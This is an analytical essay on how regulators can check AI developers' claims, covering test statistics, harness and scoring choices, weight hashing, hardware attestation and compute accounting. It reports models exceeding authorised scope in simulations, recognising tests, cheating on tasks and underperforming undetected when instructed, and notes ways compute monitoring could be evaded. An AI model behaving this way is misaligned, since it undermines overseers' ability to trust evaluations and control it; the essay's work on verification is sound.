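The researchers also calculated what can be concluded from ten failures and no successes at each of the four steps. At 97.5% confidence, that record supports the claim that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task in up to 169 attempts, if failures erase all progress. If the model keeps its progress, the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. Developers that report failures step by step should therefore explain whether failures erase progress in real use. Their conclusion also depends on the untested assumption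 that the model does no better in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points.

Statistical methods can make a small test more informative. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question in a test set was to produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows. They used this pattern to forecast rare behaviour for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

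That method works for harm that testers already know to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance of seeing a new type of failure from the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If six types each appeared once in 3,000 work sessions, a simple estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new type is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. The paper adds an upper bound to allow for an unlucky sample, and checks it in 1,000 simulated evaluations drawn from 4,961 real coding sessions. Both methods are more useful for predicting failures in ordinary use than in attacks, because an attacker looks for the unusual requests that a sample is likely to miss.

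### "This is everything it can do"

Testers who see a model succeed at a task know that it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they may have set it up badly. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages what the model remembers. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI.

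Both scores are correct, but regulators need them for different purposes. The standard harness lets them compare several companies' models under the same conditions. They need the higher score to judge what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker can build whatever harness works best.

Scoring rules can affect results even more. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower one, or about 4.6 doublings. With a doubling time of about four months, this scoring decision changed the estimate by as much as a year and a half of progress.

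It is not obvious whether a test should count successes achieved by cheating. A model that takes a shortcut has not demonstrated the skill the task was supposed to measure, but its ability to find shortcuts should also worry anyone defending a network. A government should ask for the result with and without those successes counted, and should see the test setup before accepting either.

Even a thorough test goes out of date, because users build new tools and developers train the same base model further, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A regulator can check how a developer tried to bring out a model's abilities, including how many hours its staff spent, which tools they supplied and whether they tried further training. But it cannot verify that nobody will get more out of the model next year. Any claim about a model's abilities should therefore give the date of the test and describe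 the effort behind it, and officials should repeat the test when a much better tool appears.

### "It behaves the same way outside the tests"

A model that behaves well in one test may misbehave in another. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had not tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing, yet the model did so in UK AISI's simulations. Without evidence that a test resembles real use, a regulator cannot use a clean result to put an upper limit on how often the model will misbehave with customers. Kaur measured part of the difference between tests and real use, and found that prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' questions. Real attackers' questions may be closer to the benchmarks, but there is no large public collection of them to check this against.

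Models can also often tell when somebody is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a study with co-authors from UK AISI, measured how well 12 models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than that developer's older ones.

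The study measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they then behave differently. Recognising a test could shift behaviour in either direction, as UK AISI found when it tried to interpret Astra's attacks. A tester also cannot assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about the developer's own model. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo Research, one of its outside evaluators, gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can underperform in tests without being detected when instructed to.

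*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends narrowing a safety claim when a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. A developer would then claim only that its model stayed within its permitted scope in 500 simulated runs, and would report how often the model seemed to recognise the simulation. This claim gives an official less reassurance than a broader one, but somebody can check it.

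To learn more, officials need evidence from real use. Incident reports provide some, and a developer could let outside evaluators examine a random sample of its monitoring records, with customers' personal details removed. These records would show common misbehaviour within weeks of a release. That may be too late for a model with dangerous abilities, so the records can supplement early tests but not replace them.

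### "Customers will get the model you tested"

A developer might release a different model from the one it showed the government without intending to deceive anyone. Apollo tested what OpenAI's system card calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, so somebody had to judge that the remaining changes did not matter. Models also change after release. OpenAI warns that the scores it now gives for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Two people who used a model under the same product name may therefore have used different versions.

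A government tester can use a hash to check whether a model's released weights are the same as the weights it tested. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file with a public formula, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If the tester records the hash of the weights and later gets the same hash from the released weights, the two files are identical for all practical purposes. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model today.

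With a closed model, the tester sees only the answers, so the developer could supply the right hash and run a different file. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature instead of taking the developer's word.

Some of the technology needed to verify which model is running already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a built-in key, checks its firmware when it starts, and can send signed statements. Connecting these functions to the weights of a frontier model is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that a system for confirming that the trained, tested and released models match was one to four years away. It considered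 the technology close to ready but could not say whether existing chips were secure enough. *KNOX* (2026), a research design, would record the hash of the weights with each question and answer, so that nobody could substitute another model without detection.

| Method | What it could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | That two sets of weights are identical | In use for files; requires access to the weights |
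| Signed statements from chips | What software a chip is running | Built into some chips on sale |
| Linking each answer to a hash | Which model gave the answer | Research designs |
| Replaying parts of a training run | That the training happened as described | Proposed |
| Signed records of all computing work | How much computing a developer used, and for what | Proposed |

Matching hashes show that a model's weights are unchanged, but customers use the model together with filters, standing instructions and tools, and a developer can weaken any of these without touching the weights. Even a harmless change to the weights, such as compressing them to make the model cheaper to run, produces a new hash. A law that relied on hashes would therefore have to cover the whole product and specify which changes require a new test. The American AI Security Act's phrase "substantially modified" leaves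 regulators to decide which changes count.

Until attestation is ready, a government can repeat some of its tests on the released product to check whether it is the same model. If the tested version solved 55 of 100 tasks and the public one solves 25, the public one almost certainly either is a different model or has stricter filters. But with 100 tasks, a difference of up to about 14 points could be chance, so the tests could miss a substitution that changes the score by less than that.

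### "We have no other model"

Officials who test the model a developer hands over learn nothing about the ones it keeps. To support the claim that it has no stronger model, the developer would have to account for all its computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce signed receipts for the work they do. The developer could add up these receipts to show, for example, that it had not trained any model with more than a certain number of operations.

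Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations a second, and uses them at 40% of that speed. In 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), they can perform

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 operations

If a company performs about 10^26 computing operations a month, as many as California's threshold for a frontier model, and its records account for 95% of them, the missing 5% is about 5 × 10^24 operations a month. That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold in two months, so nearly complete records could still miss a powerful model. Reaching California's threshold with the missing operations would take about 20 months, so this accounting is better at ruling out the largest secret projects than smaller ones.

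The records also have to be accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a company could hide undeclared work by overstating how much computing its declared work required. To detect this, a regulator would need an independent measurement of how heavily the chips were used. Under another proposal, called proof of training, the company would save copies of a model at intervals during training so that an inspector could repeat short sections and compare the results.

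None of this covers chips the regulator does not know about. *The Closing Window* considers smuggled hardware, chips in secret military sites and successful attempts to defeat the monitoring. A private company could more simply hide a project by renting a data centre abroad. A company also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

Ordinary inspection may be more useful for now. A company that shares its chips among several teams will usually have logs of who ran what, as well as electricity bills and purchase records. An inspector could cross-check these and interview staff. Evaluators working inside the company could do the same continuously. They might still miss a small hidden project, but a large one would involve many employees, any of whom might report it.

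The same limits apply to the claim that a developer's report is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that self-reported test results provide very little confidence on their own. Some omissions and errors will be unintentional. OpenAI noticed that it had configured a health benchmark wrongly, and it announced the mistake and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after the launch. An official with only the first report could have found the error by rerunning the test, but not by reading the report more carefully.

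### When the answer arrives too late

Some claims, such as those tested in uplift studies, can be checked in principle, but the check takes longer than the model takes to become obsolete. One randomised uplift study ran from June to August 2025 and had 153 novices do biology laboratory work, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. The group with AI models did not complete the full set of tasks significantly more often.

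The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, but its results did not appear until February 2026, after developers had released several stronger models. The laboratory phase alone lasted up to three months, while Executive Order 14409 allows the government 30 days. Even if the NSA recruited every volunteer in advance, it could not complete such a trial before a model's release.

Faster tests gave more alarming results. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to work out why an experiment had failed. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a model may know the answer while a beginner does not know what to ask, fails to recognise bad advice or lacks the manual skill to follow it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and later models may help beginners more.

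Kaur usefully compares AI testing with drug research, where researchers often measure something quick, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome they care about, such as heart attacks. They can rely on the quick measure only after establishing that it predicts the outcome. A government could treat AI tests the same way. Every year or so, it would run a large trial in which novices use AI models, give the same models the quick tests, and see which tests predicted how the novices did. It could then use those tests on new models within a 30-day window. The trials would always cover older models, but they would show officials how far to trust the quick tests.

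### Open-weight and foreign models

American and British regulators usually see nothing of a Chinese open-weight model before its release, but afterwards they can verify more about it than about most closed models, because they have the weights. They can also keep the exact file and test it again years later with better tools. Charnock and colleagues consider such lasting access important for independent checks, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw an old version at any time.

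A regulator cannot tell from a model's weights how much computing power the developer used, whether it copied a competitor's model, or what it is training now. Users who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so a claim that the safeguards hold means little. For a foreign closed model, officials may have access only to the public product, with its filters on and its version subject to change without notice. They cannot visit the developer's offices or question its staff unless the developer's government agrees.

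### What each claim rests on

The table sorts a developer's main claims by how a regulator could check them. "More access" means access to versions of the model without safeguards, the model's internals, company records or staff.

| Claim | Checkable now | Checkable with more access | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Yes, by repeating the task | | |
| The model cannot do X | An upper bound for the version and setup tested | A lower bound on what safeguards or poor prompts hid | That no better method will bring X out |
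| Tests found its full ability | That it has at least this much | How hard the developer tried | What later tools and training will add |
| The safeguards hold | Whether known attacks work | Whether weaknesses known to the developer remain | That no unknown attack exists |
| It behaves the same outside tests | Public incidents | Common behaviour, from records of real use | Rare behaviour and new situations |
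| Customers get the tested model | Yes for open weights; only large differences for closed models | Exact identity, once attestation is ready | Small changes to closed models |
| Training used this much computing | A rough outside estimate | Logs, bills and chip records | Work on undeclared chips |
| No stronger model exists | No | Whether known chips trained one | Unknown chips and outside projects |
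| The developer deleted every copy | No | Deletion from known machines | Copies elsewhere |
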